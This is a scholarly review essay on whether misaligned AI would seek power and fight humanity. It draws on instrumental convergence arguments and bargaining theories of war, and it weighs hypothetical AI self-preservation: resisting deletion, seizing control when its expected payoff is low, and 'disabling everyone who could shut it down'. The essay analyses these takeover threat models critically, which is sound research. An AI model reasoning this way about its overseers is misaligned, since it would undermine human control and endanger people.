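Gallow then asks what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. In a single choice between two acts with different consequences, such desires are as likely to favour one act as the other. This is only limited evidence against instrumental convergence, because agents gather resources to be better placed for later choices. For sequences of choices, Gallow finds biases towards acts that leave more choices open, towards leaving less to chance, and towards keeping one's present desires. Southan, Ward and Semler, however, deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement,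 new technology or resources.

Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A defender of the argument for catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Whether they would go that far depends on what else they value and how much. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have the wrong values but would not be a threat.

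He describes two ways an AI's values could be bad enough. It might care far too little about human disempowerment, or it might care a good deal but care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the disempowerment. Suppose an AI counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 and each new theorem as a gain of 1. If disempowering people would let it prove 2,000 more theorems, it gains on balance. But if its interest in theorems levels off, so that no number of them is worth more than 500 in total, disempowering people to prove theorems is always a net loss. The AI cares equally about people in both cases, so the different result comes from the limit on how much it values theorems.

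Svarc illustrates the objection with a father who needs some power and resources to look after his children. It doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest. Svarc contrasts Bostrom's thesis with a much stronger claim that he calls Instrumental Power Risk. This is the claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of achieving everything it wants is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. He thinks that Cappelen and colleagues needed the stronger claim and gave no argument for it. He concedes that more capable agents may use more resources, but says they may also have more varied goals, which could include deference to people or a dislike of violence.

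Defenders often reply that an AI may pursue a single goal with none of these scruples. In Stuart Russell's well-known example, a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more treatments. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds. This is decent evidence that language models can recognize the moral objection, but much weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act if it had the opportunity.

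Thorstad challenges the mathematical results by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If nine of these states are added to the example with the corridor and the three rooms, the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland nine times out of twelve, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong, presumably because a clever agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same, then we cannot learn what agents want by counting states.

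Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real systems by shuffling rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would be dangerous, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. His upbringing made his actual values much more likely, and training might do the same for an AI. Whether training methods will do so reliably is an open question that the theorem does not address.

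An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. According to Thorstad's summary in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the agent doesn't mind draining a region whose condition it doesn't care about, and it prefers to do so if the resources would do more good elsewhere by its own standards. Anyone living in that region has interests opposed to the agent's, even if the agent has no attitude toward them. But the model assumes this indifference, and the survival half of the argument also relies on an assumption of indifference. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that a defender of the argument must assume either that an AI places no final value on things like human welfare, or that its other goals can often outweigh the prospect of catastrophe.

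Wants can also be limited in time. Grace remarks that a player who cares most about winning her current timed game of chess should not spend her minutes raising money for better chess lessons. Omohundro's argument gives his chess computer a reason to stay on until the game is over, but no reason to care what happens afterwards. Grace also doubts that every system that works towards a goal will take every effective opportunity to advance it. An AI might plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, yet have no tendency to look for ways of controlling everybody's brains, because nobody designed it to do that.

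### How far power predicts an agent's choices

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea of convergence and tries to say how much. He measures an agent's power by the range of prospects it can bring about, where a prospect assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one situation offers every prospect that another does, and others too, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even take some risk to get it. Survival usually counts as a gain in power, because a dead agent has only one prospect, and a living agent could normally bring about the same one by doing nothing.

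Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which of the two an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. In an example adapted from his, an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can choose either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25% and leaves the rest at about 8% each. An agent that would be happy with all but one of the outcomes should take the veto, which makes a good outcome certain instead of about 92% likely. An agent that cares about only one outcome should take the boost, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Without knowing how easily the agent is satisfied, we can't say which choice is more likely.

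The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly. Most goals would give it reason to seek such power, unless it already expects a very good outcome without it or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney thinks we can infer relatively little about a world of many agents, none of whom can hope for that much power. He also points out that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be enough to worry about, so critics need to show more than that power-seeking is not typical to establish that the risk is small.

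Even an agent that does seek power need not take it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They all like the same toppings, and each would go along if another asked for something different, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring, one person can be sure of getting his choice only if the others cannot block it. So instrumental convergence does not make interests opposed by itself, but it does when the parties disagree about what to do with the power and neither will give way.

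### Harsh treatment as a motive

In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to Svarc's general point that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. Similarly, a state may seek power and still give some weight to the welfare of foreigners. They respond by assuming more about the conditions in which AI systems will live. People might constantly delete them and replace them with better models, take the products of their labour, and frustrate most of their goals. Such treatment, they argue, would make a desire for survival or power more likely to lead to catastrophe.

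This fits Tarsney's condition that agents are less tempted to seek near-absolute power if they can already expect something good without it. Suppose an AI could try to seize control with a 30% chance of success. It values success at 1 and failure at 0, so the attempt is worth 0.3 to it. If it expects 0.5 from carrying on as it is, it has no reason to try. If people treat it so badly that it expects only 0.2, the attempt becomes worthwhile. As with the red objects and the cubes, the AI's values stay the same, but a change in its circumstances gives it a reason to challenge people.

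Cappelen and colleagues break the estimate into three parts: the chance that the AI will seek power and survival, the chance that people will treat it very badly, and the chance of catastrophe if both happen. With made-up values of 60%, 50% and 10%, the result is 3%. If people could reduce the chance of very bad treatment to 10%, the result would fall to 0.6%. They say their argument requires only that this consideration lower the probability of alignment by a few percentage points, which is a far more modest claim than saying that almost any AI will want to disempower humanity.

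The argument also depends on what the AI wants. Deletion stops a system from pursuing goals that extend into the future, but a system that cares only about finishing today's task loses nothing if its operator replaces it tonight. Treatment that would be cruel to a person might therefore give such a system no motive for conflict.

### Judging a claim of opposed interests

The claim that an AI built to prove theorems will have interests opposed to ours is too vague to assess until we know which resource the two sides would compete for. It might be computing time, electricity, land, or control over whether the system keeps running. People who make the same argument can have different resources in mind, and the claim may be true for only some of them.

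Whether different values lead to opposed interests also depends on how scarce the resource is. If the AI proves theorems on machines that would otherwise stand idle at night, it takes nothing from anyone except the electricity, but if every machine is busy, each hour it uses is an hour somebody else loses. Scarcity can change quickly, and people can often reduce it, for example by building more machines, though this helps only as long as the AI's demand doesn't grow just as fast.

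Whether an AI with different values has interests opposed to ours depends on whether there is a limit to the resources it will use. A limited goal does not guarantee such a limit. Turner and colleagues recall Marvin Minsky's example of an AI whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and which turns the whole planet into computing hardware. The AI wants only one proof, but if the proof is hard enough, more hardware always improves its chances a little, so an AI that cared about nothing else would always want more. A limit might come from a fixed resource budget, a deadline, or another value that the AI would have to sacrifice to get more.

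Control over the off switch is a harder case than computing time, because production can't make it less scarce. If people want to be able to stop the system whenever they choose, and the system's goals require it to keep running, only one side can have the final say and both want it, as Francis I and Charles V both wanted Milan. The opposition disappears if the system has no reason to keep running once its task is done. If it does have a reason, the two sides may still be able to agree on when people can use the switch.

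## When opposed interests lead to fighting instead of a settlement

Even if an AI system and the people around it have opposed interests, whether over electricity, computing time or the off switch, they could still agree on who gets what. Both have a reason to, because a fight would destroy part of what they are fighting over. The political scientist James Fearon described why sides fight anyway as the central puzzle about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that showing that one side expects to gain by fighting is not enough to explain a war. An explanation also has to show what kept the two sides from a settlement that both would have preferred.

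### The bargaining range

Sides A and B both want a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the whole pot. A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. On average, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B.

A prefers any share above 0.5 to war. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 0.3, which means A gets less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, and these shares are the bargaining range. If *p* is A's chance of winning, and *c*A and *c*B are what each side loses by fighting, whoever wins, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width is the sum of these losses, so both sides prefer some settlement to war whenever fighting causes any loss.

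The two sides in this example have completely opposed interests over how to divide the pot, yet both prefer some settlements to fighting, so opposed interests alone do not explain fighting. One side's unhappiness with its current share does not explain it either. If A holds only 0.3 of the pot today, it would rather fight than keep that share, but B would rather hand over about another 0.2 of the pot than fight. A stronger side can demand more, but there is still a range of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, that range would run from 0.7 to 0.9.

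Fearon's result depends on some assumptions. Both sides must recognize that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer a coin toss for everything at stake to a guaranteed half of it. The sides must also be able to divide what is at stake as finely as they like. Fearon also treats each side as a single decision-maker. He sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, although he thinks such wars are very important in practice. A company or a government might likewise start a fight with AI systems because most of the damage would fall on other people.

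### Private information

Now suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war and will accept no less. B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it will let A have at most 0.5, and no share satisfies both. This happens whenever the gap between the two estimates (here 0.4) is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting (here 0.2).

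Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only if at least one has private information, such as knowledge of its own weapons, plans or willingness to fight. The parties could in principle avoid war by telling each other what they know, but each can also get a better deal by misleading the other.

Suppose humans know that an AI's chance of winning a war is either 0.3 or 0.7, and think the two equally likely. The AI knows which it is, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. A weak AI would settle for 0.2 of the pot, and a strong one for 0.6. If the humans offer 0.6, they get peace for certain and keep 0.4. If they offer 0.2, they keep 0.8 when the AI is weak, but when it is strong they get a war worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to them. The low offer gives them 0.5 on average, so it is the better bet even though it carries a 50%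 risk of war. A strong AI would announce its strength to get the higher offer, but a weak one would make the same claim, so the humans have no reason to believe it.

A side can convince its opponent that it is strong by doing something a weaker side would not dare to do, such as mobilizing its army, but such actions can themselves lead to war. It may also be unable to show evidence of its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Russia saw no need to compromise. According to Fearon, Japan could not correct the mistake, because Russia would not have believed claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI whose strength lay in a computer network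 flaw that only it knew about would have the same problem, since anyone who was shown the flaw could repair it.

Private information explains why some wars start better than it explains why they last. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, repeats Fearon's later observation that after a few years of civil war the fighters usually have a good idea of each other's strength and determination, yet many go on fighting. Powell adds that Britain grew more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939 and became more willing to fight as a result. If private information were the only obstacle, learning more about the other side should have made a settlement easier.

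### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that agree exactly on the odds of winning may still fight if they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. This commitment problem arises when no court or government can enforce the agreement and one side will later have a reason to break it.

Suppose an AI and humans compete for a pot of 1 in each of two periods. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.3 today and 0.8 later. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and whoever wins a war today keeps the pot in both periods. Suppose also that if peace lasts, the AI will later concede only what humans could expect to get by fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

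| | Humans' total | AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack today** | 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| **Humans wait and get everything today** | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| **Humans get everything today and a binding promise of 0.4 later** | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |

Even if the AI gives the humans the whole pot today, waiting is worth only 1.1 to them, so they attack. Both sides would be better off than in a war if the AI made a binding promise to give the humans 0.4 later. But the AI will be able to get 0.9 by then, and nothing will force it to settle for 0.6. The humans can foresee this, so they do not accept the promise.

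The result depends on how hard the AI bargains later. If it conceded everything above its own value for war, which is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, the humans would get 0.3 later and 1.3 in total, the same as they get by attacking. With a rise to 0.85 instead of 0.8, they would attack despite this concession. Powell uses this more generous assumption to show that, in general, bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus the parties would share by not fighting. A gradual shift is less dangerous because the side that is still ahead can be compensated a little at a time.

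According to Fearon, the declining side in such a case attacks because it dislikes the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In the example, the humans know that the AI never plans to hurt anyone, but they strike because a stronger AI would drive a harder bargain. Fearon adds that the rising side may want to limit its own growth to avoid being attacked. If the AI could guarantee that its chance of winning a war would rise only to 0.5, the humans could count on getting 0.4 of the later pot. They would then prefer peace as long as they got more than 0.9 of today's pot, and the AI would get nearly 0.7 in total instead of the 0.5 it would get from war.

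An advantage to whoever strikes first can cause a similar problem. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if B attacks, and fighting loses each side the equivalent of 0.1 of what is at stake. A will then attack unless its share is at least 0.65, and B will attack unless A's share is at most 0.55, so under any division at least one side gains by attacking. This is worse than an assurance game, in which each side would keep the peace if it trusted the other to do so.

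Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, in large part because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both clearly wanted to avoid. Small concessions of this kind prevent a settlement only if even the smallest possible transfer changes the odds of victory a lot. If the parties could trade territory in small enough pieces, they could adjust the odds gradually.

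### Goods that cannot be divided

Some disputes seem to be over things that can't be divided. Only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain, and perhaps only one party can make the final decision on whether an AI system keeps running. Fearon accepts that indivisible goods could cause war in theory, but he doubts that they often do. The parties can usually pay compensation, bring other issues into the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families.

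Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If the pot in the original example cannot be split, war gives A a 0.6 chance of winning it, at a cost of 0.1. A lottery with the same odds gives A the same chance at no cost, so it is worth 0.6 to A instead of 0.5, and 0.4 to B instead of 0.3. Both should prefer the lottery. But if B loses the draw, it could still go to war and expect 0.3 instead of nothing. Unless something binds the loser to accept the result, A has little reason to take part. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

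The same reasoning applies to parties that like to gamble. Suppose A values each share at its square, like the parties in the earlier example whose project needed nearly all the machines at once. War is still worth 0.5 to A, but A now needs a guaranteed share of about 0.71 to match that, and B will give up at most 0.7, so no guaranteed division is acceptable to both. A lottery that gives A a 0.6 chance of everything would again suit both, if they could rely on the loser to concede.

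### Goldstein's case for AI–human war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI & Society*, July 2025), Goldstein argues that AI and humanity may lack the usual reasons for peace. He assumes AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. His model would apply little to much weaker systems, which pose little threat, or to much stronger ones, which would risk little by fighting. He finds a significant chance of war if systems that meet these assumptions exist, but he does not show that they will exist or try to quantify that chance.

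Each party also has to be able to act as a group. Goldstein imagines AI systems first organizing strikes against the companies that employ them, then pooling money for research that benefits them all, and eventually funding police forces strong enough to resist a small state, although scattered systems could also fight without a government. These routes are possible, but he offers no evidence that AI systems will take them. If they don't, a settlement between "AI" and "humanity" makes little sense, because nobody could agree to it on behalf of either side.

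*Hard-to-measure capabilities.* Human armies fight with familiar kinds of weapons, often against enemies they have fought before. A war between people and AI systems would have no precedent, and much of it might take place on computer networks. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm the AI side. Researchers test AI systems with benchmarks, such as multiple-choice exams, but nobody knows how to convert a score into a chance of victory. Researchers also only partly understand how the systems make decisions, and a system that behaves predictably in tests can do something surprising in a new setting.

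Goldstein recognizes that this shows only how hard the odds would be to estimate. War requires the two sides to disagree about the odds, but both might be equally unsure. Shared uncertainty could even help keep the peace if both sides dislike risk. He therefore gives reasons to expect disagreement. People and AI systems may analyse the same data in different ways, either side may bluff, and people may be overconfident.

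Overconfidence on one side can be enough to prevent a settlement. Suppose an AI has a 0.3 chance of winning and knows it, while its human opponents are certain that they would win. If fighting would do each side harm worth 0.1 of what is in dispute, the AI will not accept less than 0.2 of it, and the humans will not offer more than 0.1. Such a war would fall outside Fearon's account of rational war, because the humans' certainty comes from a failure of reasoning and not from private information. But Fearon suspects that limits on reasoning may be a more important cause of disagreement about power than private information is. He knew of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's firmness in a crisis as evidence that they had overestimated their own chances of winning.

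Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power quickly. Their performance improves predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems that help build better AI systems may speed up their own improvement. Historians have linked several crises to smaller shifts in power than AI might cause. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and some German leaders in 1914 wanted to fight Russia before its army grew stronger.

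How far this evidence supports the conclusion depends on what AI systems get better at. The model concerns the chance of winning a war, and Goldstein argues that test scores are little guide to that. A system could improve greatly at mathematics without becoming any harder to switch off. Human power could grow too, especially if people have other AI systems on their side. It is also uncertain how often a coming shift in power is enough to start a war. Fearon says Germany's worries about Russia made it much more willing to risk war in 1914, but he doesn't think they caused the war by themselves.

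Goldstein thinks two likely disputes would be especially hard to settle: whether AI systems may improve themselves, and whether people may switch them off. Any agreement about either would change the balance of power. He sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, since even a limited right to improve would shift some power. But Fearon's point about the islands suggests this is too pessimistic. If AI systems could improve in small steps, and people could check each step, the parties could adjust other terms as they went. A compromise would be much harder if one permitted step could lead to a sudden leap.

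*Missing focal points.* Even countries at war usually observe some limits. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they settle on these limits without discussion by choosing focal points, boundaries so obvious that each side expects the other to notice them, such as a shoreline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits last partly because each side can retaliate in kind against a breach, so a country that bombs its enemy's cities puts its own at risk.

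Many of these boundaries might not apply in a war with AI systems. The AI side might have no territory, cities or civilians. Many of the data centres it ran on could be inside human cities, so people might be unable to destroy them without killing their own neighbours. Goldstein fears that without anything comparable to threaten or spare, the war could become total even if both sides wanted to limit it.

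Missing focal points explain why a war might get worse, but not why it would start. In the bargaining model, they could even make war less likely, because the prospect of a more destructive war widens the bargaining range. If each side's losses from war rose from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first example, A's possible share would run from 0.3 to 0.9 instead of from 0.5 to 0.7. But if the extra destruction fell only on humans, every settlement added to the range would be worse for them than those already in it. Humans would have more reason to avoid war, and the AI could demand more in return for peace.

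### Goldstein's remedies

To prevent the two sides from disagreeing about their odds of winning, Goldstein suggests better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI systems that analyse information much as humans do. To slow shifts in power, he would limit the growth of AI capabilities and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. To supply focal points, he would make the two sides more alike, for example by separating civilian from military AI systems, giving some AI systems bodies, or giving them a territory of their own such as Antarctica. He also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of published "price lists", which might pair each human city with a computing centre that people would destroy if AI systems destroyed the city.

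The two-period example shows roughly how strict a cap on AI capabilities would have to be. If the AI concedes only what humans could get by fighting, humans prefer waiting to attacking as long as the AI's later chance of winning stays below 0.6. The cap could therefore allow some growth in capabilities, but both sides would have to believe that it will hold. A secret breach would bring the commitment problem back.

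Better tests are also limited because they work best for abilities that a party can reveal without losing them. A side that relies partly on surprise has a reason to resist the test, as Japan had a reason to hide its war plans from Russia.

Goldstein would also encourage trade with AI systems, in part through property and contract rights, so that both sides have more to lose from war. But in the two-period example, raising the cost of war to humans from 0.1 to 0.2 would not stop them from attacking. An attack would then be worth 1.2 to them, while waiting would be worth only 1, because the AI could now leave them nothing later without provoking an attack. Their cost would have to exceed 0.4 for peace to be the better choice. The AI would do more for peace by leaving humans a larger share than it had to, or by finding a way to guarantee them one.

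Goldstein's political proposals are in tension. He suggests making it hard for AI systems to act together by building them to think in different ways and giving each a strong loyalty to a human country. Schelling observed that one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot coordinate. But Goldstein also considers creating a democratic AI state, because democracies have almost never fought one another. A state would make it much easier for AI systems to act together, whether to sign a treaty or to fight a war. The evidence about democracies comes from human ones, and we don't know whether it would hold for a state whose citizens were software.

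### Incompatible demands and spite

Fearon, Powell and Goldstein mostly consider parties that want resources for themselves and have a limited ability to prove anything to each other. Advanced AI systems might differ in both respects. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, starts from the same puzzle and identifies two causes of conflict besides private information and commitment problems. It is mainly about conflict between AI systems, but the same causes could also operate between AI systems and people.

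Highly capable AI systems might solve some of the problems that lead humans to war. One system could let another inspect a copy of it, and the copy could pass on only the information needed to reach a deal. The two could also build a successor designed to carry out their treaty. Clifton gives three reasons this might fail. AI systems might be able to start a destructive fight before they are able to inspect one another or redesign themselves. A system that stopped to make itself transparent might fall behind its rivals. And a very complex system's willingness to fight might be too complicated for anyone to verify. The proposal solves even less of the problem when one party is human, because people cannot hand over copies of themselves for inspection.

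The ability to make firm commitments can itself lead to fighting. Suppose Alice and Bob must each commit to a demand before learning the other's. Each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will demand 40% of the pot and a 20% chance that the other will demand 60%. A fight is worth 20% of the pot to each. Demanding 60% then has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 of the pot, while demanding 40% is worth only 0.4. Both therefore demand 60% and fight, even though each took a sensible risk and neither was lying or likely to break a promise. Clifton calls this miscoordination and points out that a stronger ability to commit does not solve it.

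*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 forum post, develops this problem with a model in which an AI can commit itself to a rule instead of a fixed demand. For example, it can commit to accept no less than half unless it can prove that the other side would give in. Each AI also decides when to commit and how much to learn about the other first. An AI may refuse information so that its rival gains nothing by committing early, but the rival may do the same. The model does not assume that the two will reach an equilibrium. Clifton suggests a partial safeguard, in which parties agree in advance to another round of bargaining if their first demands clash. He also warns that making commitments more credible could encourage threats and so lead to greater losses.

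Clifton's other addition is what an agent wants from the conflict itself. A purely spiteful agent wants the other side to do badly, and an unforgiving one would rather punish an opponent forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. In these cases, conflicting values come closest to causing a fight directly. But agreement is possible even with considerable spite. In the first example, A needs a share of 0.5 to prefer peace. If A values B's losses as much as its own gains, it needs 0.6, which B would still concede. The range of settlements both would accept disappears only if A cares about nothing except B's loss and so needs 0.7.

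Goodwill has the opposite effect. If A counts B's gains at half the value of its own, it will settle for as little as 0.3. An imperfectly aligned AI might therefore be much easier to bargain with than an indifferent one. Clifton thinks extreme spite is unlikely but suggests that training could produce milder forms. If developers keep the systems that score highest relative to their opponents, a system can do well by giving up some of its own performance to damage a rival's.

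Whether AI systems settle with one another could matter greatly to people. In their response to the philosopher Leonard Dung, Cappelen and colleagues consider a world with many superintelligent AI systems, some aligned with human interests and some not. If half were aligned, and all of them bargained instead of fighting, people might end up with about half of the available resources. Most people would prefer that to a 50% chance of everything and a 50% chance of destruction. But Cappelen and colleagues say this could fail if the AI systems fought, if the aligned ones were weaker, or if the others could easily destroy humanity even with aligned systems around.

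### Rival states and deterrence

Svarc's comparison of AI systems with nation-states also bears on the step from fighting to destruction. He argues that anyone who expected states to destroy humanity because they clash with foreigners would need to describe a concrete mechanism. It might involve weapons capable of this, such as nuclear ones, and the psychology of the people likely to control them. He asks for the same in the case of AI, and thinks that Cappelen and colleagues do not provide it. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes a similar case with examples from nature, where creatures with different goals often cooperate with, avoid or ignore one another.

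The bargaining model supports Svarc, since it predicts that most parties with opposed interests will settle. Private information and commitment problems explain how a war could begin, which is part of the mechanism he asks for, but they do not show that the war would destroy humanity. In the examples above, the losing side loses a pot of resources. To conclude that humanity would go extinct, we would also need an argument about what the winner does next.

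Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to the general point but see two differences. One is that their claim covers thousands of years, and a small annual risk can grow large over such a period. A constant risk of 0.1% a year, for example, adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. However, they acknowledge that states could also cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction in that time, so this does not set AI apart from other dangers.

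Their point about deterrence is a stronger reason to distinguish conflict with AI from conflict between states. States keep the peace partly because each fears the damage the other could do, which requires them to be at least roughly comparable in power. People might be unable to deter vastly stronger AI systems. If the AI in the bargaining model were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it would have no reason to accept less than the whole pot. Goldstein's three causes and Svarc's comparison with rival states both apply to a period when each side can still hurt the other.

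## Fights that start from fear or mistaken belief

In the bargaining examples, at least one side wanted more than it had, and private information or unenforceable promises kept the two sides from settling. Parties who would both be content with peace can also fight because each fears the other will attack first.

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes named three main causes of quarrel: competition, which makes men attack for gain; "diffidence", or distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. He thought that a man who distrusts his neighbours has no better protection than to overpower them before they can threaten him. Even if only a few people enjoy conquest, he argued, others who would gladly live within modest bounds have to attack too, or they will not survive for long.

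In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both men would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He asked whether a small temptation to strike first, not enough by itself to make either side attack, could grow as each side thought about what the other was thinking.

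The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed a slower version in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make its neighbours less safe. The neighbours arm in response, and the first state may end up in more danger than before. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

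### An assurance game

Suppose humans and an AI system can each either keep the peace or attack. Humans might attack by shutting the system down permanently, and the AI might attack by disabling everyone who could shut it down.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Humans attack** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game. Both sides like mutual peace best, and a side that is sure the other will stay peaceful has no reason to attack, because it would get 3 instead of 4. But a side that is sure the other will attack does better to attack too, because it gets 1 instead of 0.

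If one side believes the other will attack with probability *q*, keeping the peace is worth 4(1 − *q*) to it on average, and attacking is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*. Attacking is the better choice once *q* is more than one half.

Reaching that point takes a lot of suspicion because the victim of a one-sided attack does only a little worse than it would in a mutual fight. If losing means extinction for humans or deletion for the AI, a payoff of −10 for the victim may be more realistic. Keeping the peace is then worth 4 − 14*q*, attacking is still worth 3 − 2*q*, and a side does better by attacking once *q* is above 1/12, or about 8%. Both sides still like peace best, by the same margin as before.

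### How a small chance of hostility spreads

Now suppose humans think there is a 10% chance that the AI is hostile and will attack no matter what they do. If it is not hostile, it has the payoffs above, with −10 for the victim. Humans would attack even if they were certain that a non-hostile AI would leave them alone, because attacking would be worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 to them, while keeping the peace would be worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6.

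A peaceful AI that understands this reasoning expects the humans to attack. It would get a payoff of 1 from fighting and −10 from being attacked without fighting back, so it attacks too. It is certain about what the humans want and attacks only because of what they suspect about it. The humans end up with 1, but they would have got 2.6 on average if they could have committed to peace and the AI had known it.

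When both sides have doubts, a smaller initial fear can lead to a fight. Suppose that 5% of the opponents a party might face would attack in any case, another 10% would attack if they saw a 5% risk of being attacked, another 20% if they saw a 15% risk, and the rest if they saw a 35% risk. The first group frightens the second, which raises the risk to 15%. That frightens the third group, which raises the risk to 35%, and then everyone attacks. If the second group needed to see a 10% risk before attacking, the risk would stay at 5%.

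In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model two players who each know how keen they are to arm but not how keen the other is. Nearly all types of player would prefer that nobody armed, but there is a small chance that a player would arm regardless. The economists prove that, under some conditions, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium. But if players who would arm regardless are rare enough, letting the two sides talk beforehand can make an arms race very unlikely, even though nothing forces them to tell the truth.

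### When each side would rather win alone

If the lone attacker's payoff in the first table rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each side now does better by attacking, whatever the other does: it gets 5 instead of 4 if the other stays peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both attack and get 1, although both would have preferred mutual peace.

The two games need different remedies. In the assurance game, humans would secure peace if they could prove that they would keep it, because a peaceful AI would then have no reason to attack them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same proof would show the AI that it could safely attack. Peace there requires changing the payoffs, for example with enforceable penalties or with future benefits that an attacker would lose.

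The difference between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game also matters to the claim that conflict needs opposed interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side's favourite outcome is the other's worst, and they would fight even if they could read each other's minds. In the assurance game, they fight only if they doubt each other. Anyone who says that fear could start a war between AI and humanity therefore needs to show that the two would be in something like an assurance game.

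### Could attempts at control cause a war?

In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that an AI could come to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. If humans and the AI were each vulnerable to the other, the result could be all-out war. He therefore warns that attempts to control AI could backfire. Totschnig thinks writers such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell have neglected this danger and concentrated on the possibility that an AI would pursue its assigned objective in an unexpected way.

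The assurance game suggests that this depends on the kind of control. Suppose engineers disconnect power stations and hospitals from computer networks, so that people would lose less in an AI attack. If this raised humans' payoff from being attacked from −10 to 0, they could tolerate a 50% risk of attack instead of 8%. The AI would be no more exposed than before, and it would have less reason to expect humans to attack out of fear. In Jervis's terms, this is a defensive measure that can be distinguished from an offensive one.

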